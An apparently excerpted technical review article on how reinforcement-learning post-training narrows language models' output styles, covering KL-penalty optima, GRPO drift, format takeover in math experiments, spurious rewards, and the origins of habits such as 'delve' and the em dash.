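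Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. When judges were asked which story was better, training did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point over its base model's. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but Nik Khah and Bahreini put an upper limit of about 5 points on the increase, even for pairs that differed widely in predictability. Training more clearly strengthened the preference for longer stories in both families when judges were asked which story was more creative.

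These results are evidence against a taste that grows with each generation, at least in models with 7 billion parameters. They don't contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerns human raters. A model's choice between two stories may also differ from the preferences that DPO has built into its writing.

Each pair in the comparison set a story from one stage of training against a story from another, so the effect of predictability could hardly be told apart from the effect of stage. To separate them, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to have a single model write equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories too often contradicted themselves. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and judged the more predictable one better in six. People who prefer predictable text may therefore sometimes be avoiding mistakes, which is another reason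 for caution about the HelpSteer estimates.

### Training before the optimum

Developers approach the optimum in small steps rather than calculating it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely continue until the model stops changing.

A trained model can end up far from the optimum. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a reward model and the algorithm GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. With reward differences of this size and a weak penalty, the optimum would put nearly all the probability on a handful of answers per prompt. But on a test of creative requests, the average number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed,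 from 4.01 to 3.96. The formula predicts the direction in which training pushes a model better than it predicts where a particular run ends.

**Without a KL penalty.** Some recipes set β to zero, which removes the reference model from the objective. If lists score even slightly higher than prose, the optimum is a model that writes only lists, however rare they were before. If lists and prose score the same, the objective doesn't determine how often the model writes each. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when only correctness earns a reward, a model that always gives one correct answer and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers are equally good solutions. Which one training produces depends on the starting point and the course of training. In a database-query experiment in *ReToolSQL* (2026), the entropy of a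 model trained without the penalty fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps.

**Equal rewards during training.** Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training to maximise average reward favours whatever is already common. They analyse a simplified model in which each possible outcome has its own internal score, and show that the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

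d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here a_i is the reward for outcome i minus the current average reward. If outcomes i and j earn the same reward, a_i and a_j are equal, but the more common outcome still gets the larger update because the model samples it more often.

Suppose a model gives correct answers as lists 20% of the time, correct answers in prose 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 70%. The reward depends only on correctness. If training follows the equation until 95% of the answers are correct, the ratio of correct lists to correct prose rises from 2:1 to about 7:1. The optimum under a KL penalty of any strength keeps the ratio at 2:1.

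Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but a real run may stop long before one style takes over. When rewards are equal, the drift slows as the model improves, because the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer and a_i shrinks toward zero. A KL penalty changes the objective, and over a long enough run it would pull the ratio back toward its starting value, so a run with the penalty that stops early can be more lopsided than one that reaches the optimum.

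Other researchers disagree that the common answer has a systematic advantage. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model GRPO so that the probabilities of equally rewarded answers grow by the same percentage at each step, which keeps their ratio constant on average. Sinha and colleagues, and Lochab and colleagues, instead assume that an answer's internal score rises in proportion to how often the model samples it. Neither assumption is exactly right, because many answers share the same parameters in a real network.

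Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar still expect chance to reduce variety under GRPO. Each step uses a limited sample, so one answer can gain probability by luck, and the reward doesn't correct the imbalance. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) isolates this effect by simulating two kinds of answer with identical rewards and starting probabilities. Their probabilities drifted apart anyway, generally more with groups of 8 answers than with groups of 32.

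GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave it the same reward for either number. They used standard training with a KL penalty at a range of values of β, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which was more likely at the start. Because the rewards were equal, the optimal policy would have kept the original ratio, so the training process must have caused the imbalance.

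This result doesn't settle the disagreement, because chance alone would also favour 1. In the simplest models of random drift, an option that starts with a 70% share takes over in 70% of runs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could repeat the experiment many times and check whether 1 wins more often than its initial share predicts.

Sinha and colleagues report a similar outcome in a small grid where 35 routes led to one destination and 7 to another, with equal rewards. A policy trained with GRPO reached both destinations early in training, but by the end it almost always reached the one with more routes. If styles behave the same way, a style that fits many different answers could displace an equally good but more restrictive one.

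The training method also affects how reward and prior probability combine. In self-distillation, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe it, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a sampled correct answer. Common answers are the most likely to be sampled, and the copy gives higher probabilities to answers that resemble the one it has seen. The optimum of this method can therefore amplify differences in frequency between equally correct answers. In a simulation with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation converged on the region that was slightly more likely at the start, at every strength of the KL penalty, while GRPO with a penalty kept both.

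**Styles that never appear.** An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero in the formula, whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, though the probability of a long text can be astronomically small. In practice a style disappears from training well before its probability reaches zero, because the model has to write it before the reward can have any effect. The chance that a style with probability p appears at least once among G answers is

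1 − (1 − p)^G

When the model samples a group of 16 answers per prompt, a style it uses 20% of the time appears in 97% of groups, one it uses 2% of the time in 28%, and one it uses 0.1% of the time in 1.6%. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that the average size of the update for a rare answer shrinks toward zero as the answer's probability does. A style can therefore become rarer because others are gaining probability, until the model hardly ever produces it and a high reward can no longer bring it back.

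The optimum can be very misleading for such styles. According to the formula, a style that appears once in a million answers and has a reward advantage of 1.5 would reach 77% of answers at β = 0.1. But with 16 answers per prompt, the model would initially write in that style only about once every 62,500 prompts.

Training is more likely to reinforce a moderately rare style than a rare solution to one mathematics problem, because the style can appear in answers to any prompt. In a batch of 500 prompts with 16 answers each, a style at 0.1% would appear about eight times. If those eight answers scored well, the model could start using the style for other prompts.

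## Experiments on which style wins when only correct answers are rewarded

With mathematics problems, researchers can test which style a model comes to favor when no rater's taste affects the reward. The model can write a solution as a Python program or as a few sentences, and the reward depends only on the final answer, so a format can gain an advantage only by leading to more correct answers. If researchers also know which data set taught the model each format, they can check whether the format that wins was also the most common in the training text.

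### Three formats in one training mixture

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, had this control because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all their training mixtures contained general mathematical documents and code. They added varying amounts of three sets of solved problems, each set in its own format.

| Data set | Solutions | Format | Written by |
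|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name, which opens by repeating the question | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags, with a little text around it | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose | Llama 3.1 405B |

They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To track which format the models used, they searched the answers for the function name and the tags, and counted all other answers as prose. The checker ran any code it found, so a model that wrote a correct program didn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

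The small model, pretrained on all three sets, was writing almost only TinyGSM programs before it finished its first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. Late in training, the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of 64 fell slightly, which suggests the model had lost some useful alternatives.

In that run, the strength of the KL penalty, β, was 0.001. With β at 0.01, most answers still became TinyGSM programs, but some remained in prose. The model was about as accurate as before, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 no longer fell. The odds formula predicts a large difference between the two settings. If one format is right 5 percentage points more often than another, its odds grow by a factor of exp(5), about 150, at β = 0.01, and by exp(50) at β = 0.001, which would leave practically no trace of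 the other format. (This ignores the researchers' rescaling of the rewards, which changes the effective size of β.)

GRPO also led to a single format, but less smoothly than PPO. In one run the model moved toward prose, then switched to TinyGSM, and its accuracy dropped during the switch. The stronger penalty did not preserve other formats under GRPO. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because their version of GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

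Expert iteration changed the formats only slightly. In each round, the model writes 64 answers to each problem, and the researchers keep the correct ones, remove duplicates and fine-tune the original base model on what remains. The tuned model writes the answers for the next round. Zhao and colleagues think the change was small because each round starts again from the base model. Removing duplicates may also have held TinyGSM back, if its uniform programs were more often identical.

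### The winner is not always the commonest or the most accurate

One mixture contained TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, the small model wrote 62% of its GSM8K answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, although the corpus had 12.3 million TinyGSM solutions and about 7.2 million from the four copies. Corpus frequency was evidently a poor guide to how often the model would use each format on these questions. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote TinyGSM programs almost exclusively, even though it had used that format less often before.

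Zhao and colleagues then doubled the number of copies to eight. The new model started with similar shares of the two formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time training shifted its answers toward the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The model ended up less accurate than the one with four copies, and its accuracy fell near the end of training.

GRPO produced the same winner as PPO in both cases, which makes an unlucky PPO run a less likely explanation. But each mixture seems to have had only one pretrained model, so the difference could still come from a quirk of pretraining rather than the extra copies. The shift would have been hard to reverse once the model rarely sampled TinyGSM programs, whatever started it.

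Model size also changed the result. After pretraining on all three data sets, the model with 1 billion parameters wrote prose least often, and its TinyGSM programs were the most accurate. Reinforcement learning still made prose dominant, and the model finished more accurate than the small one. When Zhao and colleagues left out OpenMathInstruct2 and used four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the larger model ended up writing OpenMathInstruct1-style code, although the small model had ended up writing TinyGSM-style code with the same data.

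Zhao and colleagues attribute the preference for prose to the larger model's greater ability to solve problems in words. A small model gains a lot when Python does its arithmetic, while a larger one can learn to calculate reliably by itself. If this explanation is right, the accuracy a format can reach during training matters more than its initial accuracy. Prose would still need to improve quickly, before code's early advantage made prose too rare to sample.

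### How a format's advantage changes during training

Other models show such a change more directly. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, it wrote Python in 65.0% of its answers, even though nothing ran the code. The model simply wrote what it predicted the program would print. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in prose. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for prose, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

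When Shao and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers, it first used code much more often, as expected given code's higher accuracy. Code then became less common, and after 150 training steps the model used it for 237 of the 500 problems (47%). By then, about 82% of its prose answers and 74% of its code answers were correct. On the 103 problems it answered in prose both before and after training, accuracy had risen from 28% to 88%.

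Before this training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Rewarding correct answers made it use less code and more prose. On average, across the rewards that changed the model's format, 93.9% of its gain in accuracy came from problems on which it switched from code to prose.

These comparisons could mislead if a model used code mainly on easy problems or mainly on hard ones. Shao and colleagues therefore made each model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." With no further training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered that of the closely related Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, so the format itself affected accuracy.

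### Choosing a strategy for each problem

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one format took over on every problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) designed a task in which no single strategy works on every problem. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. They also replace the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't rely on familiar sums.

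In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a series of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number. It can work forward through the operations in order, or backward by undoing them from last to first. Either strategy can in principle solve either kind of problem, but working backward on an evaluation problem or forward on an inversion problem involves building up and solving an equation.

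Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. One version was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on a mixture, with the strategy chosen at random for each problem. The researchers then trained all three with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only correct answers. The table gives each version's accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

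| Solutions in the examples | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

A model with the wrong strategy did little better than guessing, which is right about 9% of the time because there are only 11 possible answers. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model never produced the strategy that would have earned more reward. The mixed model had seen both strategies, and within about 40 steps it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Its backward reasoning kept improving for much longer.

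The odds formula allows for this because it applies to each prompt separately. On inversion problems, the model that had learned only backward reasoning was right 28 percentage points more often than the model that had learned only forward reasoning. At this experiment's β of 0.05, a lead of that size multiplies the odds of backward reasoning by about 280. On evaluation problems, forward reasoning led by 85 points, so the same reward made forward reasoning more likely.

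Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the training with evaluation problems making up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, and the share of forward reasoning rose or fell to match. With 90% evaluation problems, forward reasoning went from about half of the answers to about nine-tenths, a ninefold increase in its odds. This happened because the training set contained fewer inversion problems, not because the model had come to favour forward reasoning on them. Counting only the total can therefore make this kind of selection look like amplification.

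One could separate the two explanations by giving a model trained on the 90% mixture a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of problem. Its share of forward reasoning should drop back to half if it has learned to choose by problem, but stay high if it has acquired a general habit. Counts of ordinary styles are ambiguous in the same way. If training on recipes and software instructions made lists more common, the total wouldn't show whether the model used them only where steps need numbering or also in letters of condolence.

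One format probably won in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, rather than different formats winning on different problems, because GSM8K problems are so alike. They are all short word problems, so a format that helps a model with one is likely to help with most of the others.

### Random rewards and the use of code

Shao and colleagues also tested random rewards, giving each answer a 1 or 0 by virtual coin toss. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, a random reward is as likely to make an answer less probable as more probable, so the effects should cancel out on average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless increased its use of code from 65.0% to 95.6%, and its accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for real rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse.

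The same study found that other flawed rewards had a similar effect. Rewarding particular wrong answers raised the model's accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer with something in the final-result box raised it by 13.8 points. Both rewards led the model to write code more often. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the accuracy gain disappeared, which suggests that most of it had come from writing more code.

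In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a feature of GRPO, but left the mechanism open. The revised version of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation. With clipping, GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it reaches a set multiple of its old value, typically 1.2. If code starts at 60% and prose at 40%, a batch that happens to favour code can raise it to 72%, while a batch that favours prose can raise prose only to 48%, leaving code at 52%. Code then averages 62%, a slight gain. But GRPO also limits decreases, and in this example that limit favours prose, so it isn't obvious from the arithmetic alone that clipping favours the more common option.

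Shao and colleagues' experiments support the explanation, though not very firmly. Code became more common with clipping, but it did not increase in the same way when they removed clipping by any of three methods. However, runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some became much more accurate by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and almost the same settings. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. However, they found that clipping makes the model's output less varied under random rewards. This could make a common format more common even if accuracy doesn't improve,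 but they did not track the use of code.

Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable. They argue that random rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. Their formula does show less damage when almost all the answers are right, but only because correct rewards would have added less. Under random rewards, the average push toward correct answers is exactly zero, however many there are, so their account doesn't explain why strong models improve, though it may explain why they are more stable.

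**Chance and the choice of algorithm.** Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with the two algorithms that follow the average reward most faithfully. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, did not. The toy result supports the claim that GRPO can amplify a common behaviour without the reward favouring it, though clipping may not be the whole reason.

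The rise in code could be due to luck. With random drift alone, code would take over in about 65% of runs, the same as its starting share. Shao and colleagues report four successful runs, with reward probabilities ranging from 0.001 to 0.7. If success meant that code took over, random drift would produce four successes out of four about 18% of the time.

**Memorised problems.** Other objections concern the accuracy gain more than the change of style. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Its rate on a newer set of problems was zero, so it had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved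 its accuracy and random rewards did not.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced part of the gain to middle layers of the trained model that trigger the recall of memorised answers. Accuracy also rose slightly on problems the model had not memorised, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that the model was adapting to the expected format.

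Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers underestimate how well the models did before training, so much of the improvement may come from learning to work with the test's format. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. Telling the untrained model to use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, not far below the roughly 71% it reached after training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues also found that the base model did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and that training removed most of that difference.

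Memorised problems and a low starting score don't undermine the measurement that matters most for style, which is Shao and colleagues' count of Python in the model's answers. Memorisation might even help explain that count, if the model had memorised many of the solutions as code. The weak points of the evidence are the small number of runs and the disagreement about the cause.

### From code and prose to other styles

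Unlike most choices of style, the choice between code and prose affects whether the answer is right. Bold text and em dashes probably don't affect correctness, so by the odds formula, a reward for correct answers should not change how often the model uses either.

A small piece of evidence suggests that rewarding only correct answers can make a model settle on one style even when another works equally well. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, so that every answer had the same general format, and tracked smaller details of the answers during PPO. TinyGSM programs repeat the question inside triple quotation marks, which in Python can be single or double. The choice doesn't change the program's result, so it didn't affect the reward. The model mixed the two at first but settled on one during training. The successful answers may have happened to contain that kind more often,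 or the model may have drifted toward whichever was already more common.

The models in *Echo Chamber* were very small by current standards, and their preferred format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model preferred prose, but a much larger one might not. Their pretraining text was also unusual because it was entirely mathematical and, in many cases, dominated by two or three rigid formats. A general corpus contains thousands of overlapping styles, most of which can't be counted by searching for a function name or tag.

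Convergence may also be less likely outside mathematics. GSM8K has one kind of prompt and one kind of reward, whereas developers train assistants on many kinds of request, which could support different styles for different tasks. Even reinforcement learning directly on a base model doesn't always remove much variety in meaning, as with the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3.

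## Tracing particular habits to their source: "delve", the em dash and the lighthouse keeper

Zhao and colleagues could trace a winning format to one data set because they had put together the training data themselves. Outsiders can't do that for the habits readers notice in commercial models, such as the word "delve", the em dash and stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, so they have to combine several kinds of weaker evidence.

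### What would show where a habit comes from

How often a habit appears in the relevant kind of text in a training stage's data shows whether the model could have learned it there by imitation. Even if the rate is high, the habit may have come from another stage whose data has the same rate. A stage that uses rewards can also be the source when the rate is low, because a reward can make a rare style common.

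Comparing the model just before and just after a training stage is more direct, but outsiders often can't do this because developers usually release only a base model and a finished one, with all of post-training in between.

To test whether human feedback could have caused a habit, researchers can ask people to choose between texts that differ only in that habit. A clear preference for the texts with the habit would mean that feedback could have caused it, as long as these people resemble the raters the developer hired.

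The best test is to retrain the model without the suspected data and see whether the habit goes away. The comparison should be with a model retrained without the same amount of other data, since any deletion changes a model a little. Nobody seems to have done this for "delve", the em dash or the lighthouse keeper. A developer can also examine its own rewards, as OpenAI did for a habit of mentioning goblins (see the next section).

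### "Delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) began by working out which words ChatGPT overuses. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise did not. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the original abstracts did.

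"Delves" had risen the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. The table compares how often four of the 21 words appear per million words in abstracts by two OpenAI models and in human text.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | PubMed | arXiv abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
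| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 0.4 |

ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" about 570 times as often as PubMed's authors. Both were writing biomedical abstracts, so genre can't explain the gap. Juzek and Ward conclude that the training text probably isn't the cause. But they could not search ChatGPT's training data, and for a few words the result depends on which corpus ChatGPT is compared with. For example, authors on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, write "surpasses" more often than ChatGPT does.

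The two OpenAI models also differ greatly from each other. GPT-4o-mini used "delves" 87% less often than ChatGPT-3.5 but "underscores" 17 times as often. If the two models learned from broadly similar web text, differences this large suggest that post-training is the cause. However, the prompts differed slightly, because GPT-4o-mini was told it was a leading scientist.

To look for other causes, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They measured each version's average entropy per word, a measure of uncertainty, on the human abstracts and on ChatGPT's. The base version averaged 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, while the chat version averaged 1.05 and 0.89. Something in post-training had evidently lowered Llama's uncertainty more on ChatGPT's kind of writing than on human writing.

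This evidence covers whole abstracts and doesn't isolate "delve" or the other 20 words. It also can't rule out an effect of the architecture, which both versions share. The base version of the newer Llama 3.1 already had slightly lower entropy for ChatGPT's abstracts than for human ones, though tuning widened the difference.

**A first test of raters.** The same researchers then recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, which gave 607 usable ratings after exclusions. People slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

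Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, the test came too late, because the raters who judged early versions of ChatGPT had no such association. The researchers had also made ChatGPT work words such as "surpasses" into the abstracts even when the original study hadn't surpassed anything, which probably made those abstracts worse.

### A second study of feedback and word choice

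Juzek and Ward dealt with both problems in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first looked for words whose use rises during post-training. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to continue, which produced more than two million words per version, and compared how often each version used each word.

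| Word | Base, per million words | Tuned, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had in the second halves of the same abstracts. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 28 were among the 814. This is good evidence that post-training increased Llama's use of these words.

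The size of the increase is less certain for the rarest words. At 0.6 per million, the base version wrote "nuanced" about once in its whole output, so one more use would have roughly halved the 84-fold increase. "Radar" is probably on the list only because a few abstracts were about radar and the tuned version stayed on topic better.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of SFT. Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to feedback, which for Llama means DPO, because they say no one has linked instruction tuning to the overuse of words. But the example answers used in SFT can also change a model's style. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 would allow the two effects to be separated more cleanly, because their developers also released a version trained with SFT but not yet with DPO.

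The second experiment tested which abstracts participants preferred. The tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, and Juzek and Ward removed any version that contained a well-known AI word such as "delve" or "realm". To score each remaining version, they took the percentage increase in each word's use from the base model to the tuned model, added these up, and divided the total by 1,000. They then chose 30 pairs of versions of about equal length, each with one high scorer (7.2 on average) and one low scorer (1.7 on average).

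The researchers recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they were left with 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test assumes that the ratings are independent, even though the same people rated many pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that accounts for these repeated ratings. It gave the same 52.4%, but they tested whether that figure differs from zero, when they should have compared it with 50%. The reported numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above chance (p ≈ 0.13).

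The word "nuanced" alone adds 8.3 to a version's score, more than the average total for a high-scoring version. Yet in pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. So these participants, if anything, disliked the word that increased most in Llama's writing. They may have come to associate it with AI, as with "delve", in which case the experiment can't show what raters thought of it before.

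If the 52.4% is real, it could still matter. It corresponds to odds of 1.10, so by the odds formula, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 would make the high-scoring version 2.6 times as likely relative to the other (1.10 to the tenth power). That increase would be noticeable, but far smaller than 84-fold or even 29-fold. A weaker penalty or example answers full of the same words could produce a larger increase.

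The model that used "delve into" most in Mahapatra's comparison was a base model, which is evidence that feedback isn't the only cause. However, that model may have learned the phrase from AI-written text.

### Is it the raters' English?

A popular explanation for "delve" is based on where companies hire raters. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the word is more common in the formal English of countries such as Nigeria. Raters there would find it natural and prefer answers that use it, and the model would then learn to use it with users everywhere.

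Parts of this hypothesis are plausible. Companies do hire many raters in the Global South, and most complaints about "delve" have come from elsewhere. But Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which samples national varieties of English, and found none in which the 21 words were especially common. This is the main evidence against the hypothesis, but it is weak because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. At its rate in ordinary news text, "delves" would appear about once in such a sample. A variety that used it three times as often would have only two or three examples, which could easily be chance.

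The 2025 experiment doesn't support the hypothesis much either. Its participants came from the right regions, but it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so even a firm preference for the high-scoring versions might be one that all English speakers share.

Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so feedback may have sped up a change that was under way. Or raters, wherever they come from, may treat certain words as a sign of quality because they have to judge unfamiliar text quickly.

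An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs to younger and older people in Lagos, Delhi and London, with and without time pressure. It would have to test words that the public doesn't yet associate with AI. Workers in these countries may also write example answers, and their vocabulary could then reach the model through SFT without anyone preferring it.

### The em dash

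Freeburg argues that the em dash is a remnant of markdown. In markdown, hyphens introduce list items and a row of hyphens separates sections, so a model that has read a lot of it learns to mark boundaries with dashes. In ordinary prose, the model can't use headers or bullets, but it can use an em dash. Post-training strengthens or removes this tendency, depending on the developer. Markdown's notation doesn't include the em dash, as Freeburg acknowledges, so the argument depends on models treating different kinds of dash as related.

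To test this, Freeburg asked twelve tuned models for essays on ten everyday subjects, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid markdown. The table gives em dashes per thousand words for seven of the models. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23.

| Model | Essay request | With "no markdown" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
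| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed nearly all headers, bullets and bold text from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their em dashes. In a separate run, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per thousand words when instructed not to use any.

Freeburg takes the surviving dashes as a sign that models treat them as both punctuation and structure. A simpler explanation is that the first instruction didn't mention them. A model would presumably keep using semicolons and the word "underscores" too, but Freeburg counted only em dashes and markdown features, so we can't compare the dashes with other habits the instruction didn't mention.

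The rates do show that post-training matters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company, and their pretraining text is unlikely to have differed enough to explain a sevenfold drop. Freeburg also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

The link with markdown is less clear. Across the twelve models, the rates of em dashes and markdown features correlate at about 0.57. The theory predicts a positive correlation, but we would also expect one if raters like both. Several of the models also come from the same company.

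If pretraining creates the tendency to use em dashes, a base model should already have it. Freeburg tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per thousand), and the tuned version wrote none in 9,241.

Four dashes are very little evidence, and they could all have come from one essay. If the two versions had the same underlying rate and each dash fell at random, all four would land in the base version's text about 5% of the time. The decrease is probably real, since Meta's tuned models also wrote no em dashes in the roughly 40,000 words of the main experiment. But the base model's rate of 0.49 is well below the human average of 3.23, so the test found no overuse that pretraining could explain. It shows only that the base model could write an em dash, which is expected of any model trained on edited English.

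The test also used a model family in which tuning removes em dashes, although the question is why tuning adds them in other families. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of their models. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because one can explain a high rate by saying that post-training amplified the tendency and a low rate by saying that post-training suppressed it.

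Open models may be a poor place to look for the source of a commercial model's habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) tested this for the Mandarin construction "not X but Y", using twelve open models from five families, including base, SFT and DPO versions. The commercial models in the study used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, against 0.9 in human text. Ten of the twelve open models used it less than 0.5 times, so there was hardly any overuse to trace from one training stage to the next.

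**Why the counts disagree.** Mahapatra found that thirteen models used em dashes, on average, at only 18% of the corpus rate, which seems to contradict the complaint that models overuse them. Most of the models were small open ones, which explains much of the discrepancy. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, and without it the average falls to about 9%.

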